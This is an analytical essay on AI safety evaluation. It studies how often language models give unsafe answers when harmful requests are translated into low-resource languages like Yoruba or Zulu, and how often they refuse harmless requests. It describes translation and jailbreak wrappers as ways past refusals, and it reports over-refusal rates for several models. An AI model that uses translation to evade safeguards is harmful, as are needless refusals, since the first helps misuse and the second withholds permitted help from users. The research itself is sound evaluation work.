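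Neuwinger and colleagues describe Llama as most vulnerable in English, which is true only when English is compared with the average of the other languages. Llama's unsafe rate was higher than its 8.0% English rate in 15 of the 59 languages. In Yoruba (16.0%), Nepali (15.7%), Japanese (14.5%) and Bengali (14.0%), it also exceeded the 13.0% rate for the original English requests. Most of the languages in the test are European, and Llama's low unsafe rates in those languages lower the average.

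A second test of 500 requests in 44 languages gave much the same ranking. Translation raised the unsafe rate from 2.8% to 10.7% for Olmo, from 3.2% to 14.2% for Apertus 70B and from 0.8% to 3.2% for Gemma. Qwen and GPT-OSS stayed below 1%, but Qwen now refused 17.0% of harmless requests and GPT-OSS refused 45.1%. Qwen's good balance on the HarmBench templates therefore does not hold for every kind of prompt.

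Even when a model's average rate of unsafe answers is low, someone who tries many versions of a request may still get one. Each HarmBench request had about 870 variants across languages, phrasings and fillings. Olmo, Llama and Apertus 70B each gave an unsafe answer to at least one variant of every one of the 200 requests, and Qwen did so for 42.5% of them. If Qwen's average rate of 0.4% applied equally to every request and each attempt were independent, 870 attempts would produce at least one unsafe answer for about 97% of requests. Its failures must therefore cluster on particular requests, which a developer could find and fix more easily than a general weakness.

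The capability threshold also depends on the type of harm. Gemma gave unsafe answers to 11.6% of requests for misinformation but only 1.3% of those about chemical and biological harm. Misinformation mostly requires fluent writing, while technical instructions also require specialised knowledge. Much of Gemma's measured rate therefore concerns harm that requires little expertise. Apertus 70B, by contrast, gave unsafe answers to 24.9% of requests about cybercrime and 18.2% of those about chemical and biological harm. The judge rated only whether those answers were unsafe, so it is unknown whether they would have worked.

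### Sixty-one configurations and the English reversal

Zhang and colleagues ran the 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times on each of 61 configurations, for about 1.9 million replies. A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, mainly the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The team then fitted a statistical model from item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

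```
P(safe) = σ( α_i × [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )
```

Here σ is the function from the preference-training formulas that turns any number into a probability, *i* is the request, *j* is the configuration and *L* is the language. The values in the last two columns are invented.

| Term | Meaning | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_j | How safe the configuration is in general | 3.0 | 3.0 |
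| δ_jL | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) it is in this language | 0 | −0.5 |
| β_i | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ_L | How much harder this language is for all configurations | 0 | 0.3 |
| τ_iL | How much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict | 0 | 1.0 |
| α_i | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones | 1 | 1 |

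In English, the sum in the square brackets is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the chance of a safe reply is 92%. In the other language, the sum is 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, and the chance falls to 67%. Without τ it would be 85%, so most of the drop in this example comes from an unusual effect of this one request in this language, perhaps caused by a mistranslation.

The replies alone are not enough to fully separate γ from τ, since a language that is hard for every model looks much like one in which many requests happen to be hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held τ close to zero for them. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that keeps τ small unless there is strong evidence against this in the data.

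The unsafe rate varied much more between companies than most accounts of the language gap suggest. It was 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude configurations, about 3% for DeepSeek, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini and 5.3% to 28.1% for Grok. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work predicts. But 22 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 Grok ones, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones.

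The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The lower Bengali rates reflect weak refusal in English rather than strong refusal in Bengali, since 12.3% is still nearly twice the highest overall rate of any GPT configuration.

The count of 22 also overstates how broad the reversal is. Models ran at up to four settings each, so the 20 Grok and DeepSeek configurations represent only about five models. On XSafety, another multilingual test set, English was again the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. That group included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than the MultiJail group, so a quirk of MultiJail is unlikely to explain the reversal.

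Poor comprehension explains little of the reversal in Grok, which seemed safer in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili than in English. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini sort the Grok replies, and it classified 2.2% as failures to understand. Correcting for these changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point and left the English rate 6 to 9 points above that of every low-resource language. The team also read 300 pairs of replies and found detailed compliance in English beside short refusals in the low-resource language. GPT-5.2 checked GPT-4.1 mini's own replies and found failures to understand in 0.32% of the Javanese ones and none in the other languages. Such failures are more likely in languages such as Zulu or Hmong, which MultiJail does not include.

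### What the 22% to 44% failure rates measure

Migone counts only the prompts that a model handled safely in English and reports the share that produced an unsafe answer after translation. The aim is to separate harm caused by translation from weaknesses already present in English.

Suppose a model responds safely to 80 of 100 prompts in English. In translation, it responds unsafely to 24 of those 80 and to 12 of the 20 it had already failed. Migone's method counts only the 80 prompts that were safe in English, so it gives a rate of 24 out of 80, or 30%. The ordinary unsafe rate, over all 100 prompts, rises by only 16 points, from 20% to 36%, because eight prompts became safe in translation and offset some of the new failures. A 30% rate by Migone's method is therefore not the same as a 30-point refusal gap.

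Random variation can inflate the conditional rate further. If a model answers harmful requests unsafely 20% of the time in every language, 20% of the requests it handled safely in English would still get unsafe answers in translation. For models whose replies vary between runs, rerunning the English prompts would show how much of the measured rate comes from chance.

Conditioning also makes models hard to compare, because each one is scored on a different set of prompts. A strict model is scored on nearly all the prompts, including difficult ones that are dropped from a more permissive model's score because it failed them in English. Migone tried three versions of the conditioning on the same replies, and nine of the ten models changed rank. The results therefore support the claim that translation can weaken safety better than they support any ranking of the models by safety.

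Garbled translations are a second problem in measuring the gap. Unsafe answers were concentrated in certain language families, which ranked in a broadly similar order across models, but the same families tended to have worse translations. The shared ranking could therefore reflect either weak safety or broken prompts. Migone found that models also differed in which families drew more unsafe answers, and that these differences remained after every statistical control. Bad prompts cannot easily explain these differences, because the models received the same translations.

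Welo Data found that unsafe rates rose by up to 25 percentage points from English to the low-resource languages. Some models' rates rose by 6 to 9 points, and a few models that were unsafe in every language changed less. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (such as Zulu, Yoruba and Swahili) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the Indo-European rate were 20%, the rate in the other two families would be about 29% to 32%.

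The company published that account in December 2025. If it describes the same replies, the rates of 22% to 44% come from models that are now at least a year old. Welo Data (2026) lists Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation, and the company sells multilingual safety evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in large gaps. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, though the paper discloses the weaknesses of its measure.

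### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. Neuwinger and colleagues' comparison includes 59 languages besides English, of which 38 are European and only five are African. Apertus 1.5 gave unsafe answers to an average of 1.9% of translated prompts, but to 9.5% in the five African languages. Migone's set includes only low-resource languages, so its average would probably be higher even with the same models.

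The change may also be abrupt. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages in four resource tiers and found a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers in every model. A test limited to the top two tiers would miss this change, which might explain some of the small gaps in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026). That benchmark covers four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect safety scores in English and across all four languages, and the average drop was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the 12 models whose English scores left room for one. Including English in the four-language average hides part of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its average in the other three languages was about 0.49.

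Translation errors can bias results in either direction. If a mistranslation removes the harmful meaning, a helpful answer may count as a failure to refuse. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), a manual check found this error in 2 of the 19 harmful prompts that a model had accepted in Latvian. If the translation is incomprehensible, the model may produce nothing harmful and look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across MultiJail, though severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme values. Native speakers wrote those translations, so the finding may not apply to machine translation into 78 low-resource languages.

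Neuwinger and colleagues used AI judges to check their translations and then asked people to rate a sample. The human ratings were high, averaging 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, but they covered only Chinese and ten European languages. No human rated the Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba or Zulu prompts. Gemma 4 wrote the translations and was also one of the models tested, which could have made the prompts easier for it to understand.

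The judges are another source of error. Two members of Zhang and colleagues' team labelled 300 replies as safe or unsafe, and their labels matched GPT-5.2's in 93% to 97% of cases. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, but for Swahili and Javanese the team relied on Google Translate. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge comes from the same family as GPT-OSS, one of the models it scored, although two judges from another family supported the direction of the main results on a sample of 5,000 replies. Judges that agree on direction can still disagree on rates, and for Yoruba the choice of judge alone can shift a rate by tens of points, as the two incompatible measurements of Gemma 2 showed.

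These problems are worse in smaller tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. Its highest rate for any one set of prompts, 24% in Yoruba, comes from six replies rated unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker had checked.

Temperature affects both the size of the gap and how reliably a test measures it. Neuwinger and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so each prompt got one fixed reply. Zhang and colleagues used temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3 and generally found more unsafe answers at higher temperatures, with replies to the same prompt varying most in low-resource languages. If a model would refuse a Swahili request seven times in ten, a test that samples one random reply will rate it either safe or unsafe on that request, and a test that always takes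 the most probable token may miss the unsafe replies. Ordinary users of chat models could still get those replies, because chat models usually sample with some randomness.

The size of the gap also depends on how a model behaves in English. Olmo's gap is large partly because its English rate is close to zero, while Llama's is negative because its English rate is high. The item response model also depends on English, since Zhang and colleagues set δ, γ and τ to zero in English and measure every other language against it. They report that choosing a different reference language would not change their main results. For the refusal threshold, however, "as reliable as in English" is a demanding standard for Olmo and an easy one for Grok, so a developer of a model like Grok could close the refusal gap without making the model safe in any language.

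### Testing the hump across languages

The hump hypothesis predicts that unsafe answers peak in languages with a moderate amount of text. Neuwinger and colleagues' results for individual languages allow a rough test. In each cell of the table, the first number is the unsafe rate and the second is the share of harmless requests refused. The tiers follow the Common Crawl cut-offs.

| Language | Tier | Olmo 3.1 32B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
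|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 0.2% / 11.7% | 5.3% / 15.2% | 8.0% / 0.7% | 0.3% / 33.0% |
| French | high | 2.4% / 11.3% | 3.7% / 11.8% | 1.4% / 9.6% | 0.7% / 27.8% |
| Chinese | high | 3.0% / 13.1% | 9.8% / 5.1% | 5.0% / 2.3% | 0.1% / 41.0% |
| Hungarian | medium | 21.9% / 0.5% | 24.0% / 2.2% | 1.2% / 8.6% | 1.1% / 20.5% |
| Hindi | medium | 18.5% / 3.0% | 10.3% / 6.5% | 5.6% / 4.6% | 0.5% / 26.7% |
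| Bengali | low | 25.1% / 1.5% | 18.2% / 1.9% | 14.0% / 1.2% | 3.4% / 14.1% |
| Hausa | low | 21.8% / 1.0% | 9.6% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 4.6% | 11.1% / 0.0% |
| Amharic | low | 7.8% / 0.8% | 9.0% / 1.8% | 9.6% / 0.0% | 3.7% / 9.7% |
| Yoruba | low | 16.8% / 1.7% | 10.9% / 0.0% | 16.0% / 0.3% | 15.5% / 3.1% |
| Zulu | low | 15.2% / 0.8% | 7.1% / 3.2% | 7.6% / 1.3% | 9.0% / 0.6% |

Olmo comes close to the predicted shape, with an unsafe rate of 2% to 3% in French and Chinese, 25.1% in Bengali and 7.8% in Amharic. The Amharic rate may be low because many of the replies are too poor to be harmful. Olmo probably has not become better at refusing in Amharic, since it refuses under 1% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones there, compared with more than a tenth in English, French and Chinese. Apertus 70B also fits, with a peak of 24.0% in Hungarian and rates between 7% and 11% in Amharic, Hausa,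 Yoruba and Zulu, although its Swahili rate is higher, at 15.6%.

Other models do not show the fall at the low end. Apertus 1.5 and Llama both have their highest rates in Yoruba, and Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS have theirs in Zulu, at 1.2% and 3.1%. If these models are better at small languages, they may already be past the low-data side of the hump in all 60, and the fall would appear only in languages with even less text. The same results would occur if refusal weakened as text became scarcer, with no fall at the bottom. Telling these explanations apart requires a test of ability in each language.

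Gemma fits neither pattern well. Its highest rates are 10.3% in Basque and 7.6% in Estonian, and its rate in Yoruba (4.1%) is below its rate in English.

The amount of text in a language is also the wrong measure for some of these comparisons. Olmo's unsafe rate is 4.8% in Galician and 18.2% in Basque, both regional languages of northern Spain. Galician is very close to Portuguese and Spanish, while Basque has no known relatives, so Olmo has much more useful text for Galician than the Galician pages alone. Script may also matter, because Hausa almost certainly has less web text than Armenian or Georgian, yet Olmo's rate is 21.8% in Hausa and about 10% in the other two, which have their own alphabets. A stricter test would order languages by effective data, including what the model gains from related languages. The training data of Olmo and Apertus is public, so researchers could count the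 text in each language, but no one appears to have published a comparison of such counts with these unsafe rates.

Another way to look for the low-data side of the hump is to have models answer in English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that unsafe answers to requests in Indian languages rose substantially when the model had to reply in English. The paper attributes some of the apparent safety in low-resource languages to models' weak writing in those languages, which is what the hump hypothesis would predict.

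The most suggestive evidence is a discrepancy within Neuwinger and colleagues' results. Apertus 8B had an unsafe rate of 4.9% in Amharic and 9.6% in Yoruba in the model comparison, but started at 31.8% and 26.7% in the training experiments. The comparison scored every reply, because the team ran it before adding a filter for degenerate replies, such as endless repetition. If the training experiments used that filter and nothing else changed, about 85% of the model's Amharic replies and 64% of its Yoruba replies were degenerate, and the unsafe rate among the rest was far higher than in the comparison. The filter cannot be the only difference, since the Swahili rate fell from 17.8% to 13.9%. But it could explain why the same model looks safer in Amharic than in English in the comparison and several times less safe in the training experiments.

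## How long the gap lasts

A data gap is a distance measured in text, so its length in years depends on how fast text in the language accumulates. If the amount available for training grows by the same factor every year, then:

```
years = log(refusal threshold / capability threshold) / log(yearly growth factor)
```

To get from the capability threshold to the refusal threshold, a body of text has to grow by the ratio between them, and the formula counts the years of growth this takes. In the opening section's invented example, the thresholds were 100 million and 1 billion tokens, a tenfold gap. If text grew 1.6-fold a year, which is also an invented figure, the gap would last log 10 / log 1.6, or about 4.9 years. The answer is sensitive to both inputs:

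| Data gap (all values invented) | Text grows 1.2-fold a year | 1.6-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 10-fold | 12.6 years | 4.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 100-fold | 25.3 years | 9.8 years | 4.2 years |

Web corpora have quickly added languages, but no one appears to have tracked how fast usable text grows each year in a single low-resource language. If that growth is slow, a language could stay in the gap for more than a decade.

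The formula also assumes that the refusal threshold stays put. Better safety training lowers it, and a developer can provide that training without any new pretraining text. If the threshold falls by a factor *s* each year while text grows by a factor *g*, the estimate becomes:

```
years = log(refusal threshold / capability threshold) / log(g × s)
```

If training text grows 1.6-fold a year and the refusal threshold stays fixed, a tenfold gap lasts 4.9 years. If the threshold also halves every year, the gap lasts 2.0 years. With the threshold halving but no growth in text, it would last 3.3 years.

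The refusal threshold is more likely to drop in one step. After 18 months of 1.6-fold annual growth, 100 million tokens become about 200 million. If the developer then adds safety examples that lower the threshold to 150 million, the gap closes with the next release, more than three years earlier than first estimated. The extra safety training that Neuwinger and colleagues gave Apertus 8B may have had a similar effect in Yoruba, where the unsafe rate fell from 26.7% to 1.2%.

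A finished model gains nothing from text that appears after its training, so its gap stays open until someone retrains or replaces it. How long the gap lasts therefore depends at least as much on release schedules and training decisions as on the growth of text. Successive generations of models are a better guide to its length than the formula.

### Ability in Yoruba, by model generation

The best public record of ability over time comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *Multilingual support* page gives each model's scores on multiple-choice questions in academic and professional subjects, as a percentage of the same model's English score. An earlier Anthropic table gives the same percentages for models from 2024 and 2025. The comparison below matches models by size, from Haiku (the smallest) to Fable.

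| Size | Earlier model | Swahili | Yoruba | 2026 model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku 3.5 | 64.7% | 46.1% | Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | 87.1% | 76.4% | Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Opus | Opus 4 | 89.5% | 78.9% | Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Fable | – | – | – | Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Yoruba scores in the earlier table range from 46.1% to 78.9%, but those two scores come from a small model and a large one. The Sonnet models allow a cleaner comparison. Their score rose from 64.9% for the second version of Sonnet 3.5 to 76.7% for Sonnet 3.7, then barely changed, at 76.4%, for Sonnet 4.

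The two tables use different tests, so the rise to 98.5% measures progress only roughly. The earlier test used professional human translations of the questions into 14 languages. The 2026 test used Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages, and let the models reason for as long as they could before answering. It also left out questions that a safety classifier blocked or that the model failed to answer, up to 1.7% of the total. Still, the smallest 2026 model scored higher in Yoruba than the largest model in the earlier table, and the change of test seems unlikely to explain all of that improvement.

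Guessing alone also earns a score above zero relative to English. If Haiku 3.5 answered 80% of the English questions correctly (an invented figure), its relative score of 46.1% in Yoruba would mean it got 37% right, compared with 25% from guessing among four options. Haiku 3.5 could barely use Yoruba, while Fable 5.2 answers these questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Multiple-choice questions test understanding and knowledge but hardly any writing. Understanding and knowledge are enough for harmful capability if the user can translate an English reply, so the leading models have very probably passed the capability threshold in Yoruba for many kinds of request.

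### MultiJail in 2023 and 2026

No equally long record exists for refusal. The closest is MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues ran in 2023 and Zhang and colleagues ran again on newer models. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results combine all ten languages, so the 2023 averages in the table are calculated from the rates for each tier to match.

| Models | Results published | Unsafe answers, ten languages |
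|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2023 | about 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 5.4% |
| GPT configurations | 2026 | 4.2% to 6.6% |
| Claude configurations | 2026 | 2.3% to 4.4% |
| DeepSeek configurations | 2026 | about 3% |
| Gemini configurations | 2026 | 3.5% to 11.8% |
| Grok configurations | 2026 | 5.3% to 28.1% |

GPT-4's 2023 average falls within the 2026 range for OpenAI's models. The best newer models do better, but there is no general decline. Within a family, newer models were not reliably safer either. The safest Claude configuration used Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, and the least safe used Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, with the same sampling settings. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate among the Gemini models and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, though the newer model's replies were sampled with much more randomness.

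The prompts have been public since October 2023, so any developer could have trained on them, which would make the newer models look safer than they are. The two teams also used different judge models, and the choice of judge can affect the results more than three years of progress does, as the conflicting MultiJail rates for Llama 3.1 8B showed.

Problems with the prompts limit what a change of a few points can show. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they checked. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car. The prompts had the same faults in 2023, but when only 3% to 6% of answers are unsafe, a few faulty prompts can hide an improvement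 or make one appear where there was none.

Some published comparisons exaggerate the progress. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 rates of 80.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 40.7% for GPT-4. Deng and colleagues measured those rates after adding malicious instructions to the prompts, so they are not a baseline for the 2026 rates.

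The difference between languages persists. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 44% of the prompts they compared were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, even after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. MultiJail therefore gives no reason to think the refusal gap in low-resource languages closed on its own between 2023 and 2026, even though ability in those languages improved greatly over roughly the same period.

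### Two versions of Apertus

Comparing two versions of one model, using the same prompts and judge, avoids most of these problems. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Apertus from September 2025 and its successor, version 1.5.

| Measure | Apertus 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, English | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe answers, average in translation | 10.1% | 1.9% |
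| Unsafe answers, Amharic | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Unsafe answers, Yoruba | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| Unsafe answers to requests in jailbreak wrappers | 31.8% | 24.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, average | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| School mathematics in English | 63.3% | 80.2% |

The average unsafe rate in translation fell by four-fifths in, at most, a little over a year. Part of the drop came from the new version refusing more requests of every kind, including a quarter of the harmless ones. The improvement was also much smaller when the harmful request was inside a jailbreak wrapper, surrounding text designed to get past refusal.

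In Yoruba, the unsafe rate rose. If degenerate replies had kept the older model's rate low, the increase reflects better Yoruba more than worse refusal. The new version refuses only 3.1% of harmless requests in Yoruba, so whatever made it more cautious elsewhere had little effect there. Of the published results, this comes closest to showing a language entering the gap from one release to the next, but it is only one language, and the unsafe rate in Amharic fell slightly.

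Neuwinger and colleagues reduced the excess refusals by giving version 1.5 their own two stages of safety training. Its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 23.2% to 6.0%, and its unsafe rate fell from 2.3% to 1.3%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the table because the team scored the training experiments separately.) The training also lowered the mathematics score from 80.2% to 72.4%.

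### Which languages developers test

Developers could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing refusal rates in low-resource languages. With each major model, they usually release a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, none of them low-resource: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It also reports ability on Global-MMLU in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa.

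Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September, reports refusal in the same seven languages. In both cases Anthropic gives only one combined rate, so readers can't compare Hindi with English, let alone Yoruba with English. The public therefore knows how well recent Claude models answer exam questions in Yoruba but not how often they refuse harmful requests in it. Anthropic may test more languages than it reports.

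The combined rates also show that refusal does not improve with every release. Without a system prompt (standing instructions for each conversation), Opus 4.8 responded harmlessly to 97.5% of harmful requests, Opus 5 to 96.3% and Fable 5.1 to 94.7%, so a forecast of steady improvement would have been wrong for these three models. Anthropic attributes most of the latest drop to answers about illegal drugs that discouraged use but gave practical detail, and it deliberately grades such answers strictly. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, Fable 5.1 reached 99.5%.

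Other companies publish less about languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for difficult requests and jailbreaks by type of harm or attack, but not by language. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* includes an automated safety evaluation "across multiple languages", but it reports the result as a change from the previous Gemini model rather than a rate, so readers can't calculate a refusal gap from it.

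Governments have tested more widely. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated judges differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of text, so automated judging can be unreliable even in high-resource languages. A developer that relied on automated judges alone could conclude too early that a gap had closed.

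### Does safety work follow ability?

Lucas and colleagues argue that when companies invest in a language, the safety work "often follows later and is thinner", with translated data, fewer human raters and less adversarial testing. They reviewed 207 studies of AI safety and found that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

That count is better evidence that there is little of this work than that it comes late. It describes published research, not the order in which companies train their models, and the search covered only papers in English. Some of the other evidence is old. The paper cites a 2024 study for a claim about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its claim that later safety training is structurally ineffective in low-resource languages rests on a Llama 2 result that reward models do no better than chance in those languages. The large improvements that Neuwinger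 and colleagues achieved in Swahili and Yoruba contradict that claim for newer models.

The system cards are better evidence of a delay. Anthropic has reported its models' ability in Swahili and Yoruba since at least 2025, but the refusal tests in its 2026 cards include neither language. This is a delay in publication, which may or may not match a delay in training.

### Safety classifiers

A developer can reduce harmful answers before the model itself learns to refuse by adding a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or replies and blocks the harmful ones. One classifier can protect many models. If it catches a share *K* of the harmful requests that the main model would answer, the rate of usable harmful answers becomes *C* × (1 − *R*) × (1 − *K*). Suppose a model could usefully answer 80% of harmful requests in a language and refuses 60%. Without a classifier, 32% of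 harmful requests get usable answers. A classifier that catches 75% of the remaining requests lowers this to 8%, the same as if the model refused 90% by itself. The calculation assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently, but a request in poor or unusual Zulu might easily cause both to fail.

Classifiers have quickly come to cover more languages. PolyGuard covers 17 and Qwen3Guard 119, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Both were released in 2025, and their training data relies substantially on machine translation from English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces an open classifier for 46 languages, including seven low-resource African languages (Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali). Its developers translated harmful English prompts together with matching harmless ones, which should help limit over-refusal. For the languages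 with the least text, they kept up to 70% of the examples out of training to measure how well the classifier generalises.

The classifier may not work well in every language on the list. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) points out that the work on PolyGuard and a similar system does not directly study Bengali written in Latin letters, Bengali mixed with English, or regional varieties, all of which users write. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports the general ability of OpenAI's classifier models in 14 languages and notes that this does not directly measure how well they classify content. Neuwinger and colleagues used the larger of these models to judge replies in 60 languages, so some of the most detailed evidence about the gap depends on a model whose ability to classify content was not directly measured in OpenAI's multilingual test.

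Classifiers also need a minimum level of ability in a language before they work in it. They can still shorten the gap considerably for a company that runs its model on its own servers. They help much less with a model that people download, because anyone can run it without the classifier.

### New languages keep entering the gap

The gap can close in each language and still never disappear, because other languages take its place. If languages enter and leave the gap at a steady rate, a result from the study of queues called Little's law gives the number inside it at any time:

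```
languages in the gap = languages entering per year × average years in the gap
```

If a hypothetical ten languages a year cross the capability threshold and each stays in the gap for 4.9 years, about 49 languages are in the gap at once. If each stays for only two years, the number falls to 20. The number reaches zero only if refusal arrives together with capability or if no new languages enter the gap.

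Models are gaining new languages. Google DeepMind advertises support for over 140 languages on its *Gemma 4 31B* page. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version in 60, an unusually broad range that still left out at least 80 supported languages. Models can also often follow requests in languages that no developer lists.

Developers might be able to predict some failures before anyone builds a test for them. Zhang and colleagues fitted their statistical model with one MultiJail language left out at a time, then used the model to predict which replies in that language would be safe. The AUC was 0.875, where 0.5 is chance. They tried this only with MultiJail's languages, so the predictions may be less accurate for a language with as little text as Zulu.

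How long the gap lasts also depends on who is using the model. For a Yoruba speaker, it ends when the model refuses properly in Yoruba. Someone who misuses a model through translation software can choose any language, so for that person the gap ends only when refusal works in every language the model can usefully handle, which could be many years later.

### Forecasts for three kinds of model

The estimates and probabilities from here on are the author's own. They apply to languages with about as much text as Yoruba or Swahili, and they use the opening section's standard of a refusal rate within five percentage points of the English rate.

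For leading closed models, the gap in a given language will probably last one to three years from when the model can first give usable harmful help in that language. The company controls every copy of the model, can add a classifier within weeks, and replaces its models often. Nawal and colleagues tested closed models, mostly from 2025, and found them still far more willing to assist with harmful requests in Igbo and Swahili than in English. The successors to those models are much better at Yoruba and may also be much better at refusing harmful requests in it, but published tests do not show whether they are.

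New open-weight models, which anyone can download, will probably take two to four years to close the gap, though old copies will keep whatever gap they had. The time will probably vary widely between developers, since Qwen3.5 already has almost no gap in most tests, while Olmo 3.1 has a large one. Methods that work on a model's internal activations or neurons could close the gap sooner, because they extend refusal without needing equal amounts of safety data in every language. But *BanglaVeilGuard* notes that these methods require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use them on Qwen but not on Claude.

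Regional models are likely to have the longest gaps. It could plausibly take five years or more before most of them come with tested refusal in the language they were built for. The fix takes little work, since about 2,000 examples restored most of Sailor2's refusal in Indonesian. But every team has to know about the problem and pay for the fix, and each new adaptation can bring the gap back.

Three predictions would test parts of this picture.

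1. **By the end of 2027, Anthropic, Google or OpenAI will publish refusal rates for a leading model in at least one language below 0.1% of Common Crawl (50%).** The rates must be separate for that language and cover both harmful and harmless requests. The companies' system cards will settle it.

2. **By the end of 2028, at least four of the six developers in Neuwinger and colleagues' comparison will have an open-weight chat model that passes in Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu (60%).** Passing means an unsafe rate no more than five points above the model's English rate and refusal of under 10% of harmless requests in each language. The test is a rerun on the same HarmBench templates, with native speakers checking a sample of the replies. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 would probably pass today, and models from the other four developers would not.

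3. **By the end of 2028, a published experiment will show harmful capability arriving before refusal as a team adds a language (70%).** The team must take a finished chat model, train it on at least 100 million tokens of a low-resource language, and test it before and after on the same harmful requests. The prediction comes true if ability in the language improves and the unsafe rate there rises by at least ten points. If several such experiments appear and none finds a rise, the case for a data gap will be much weaker.
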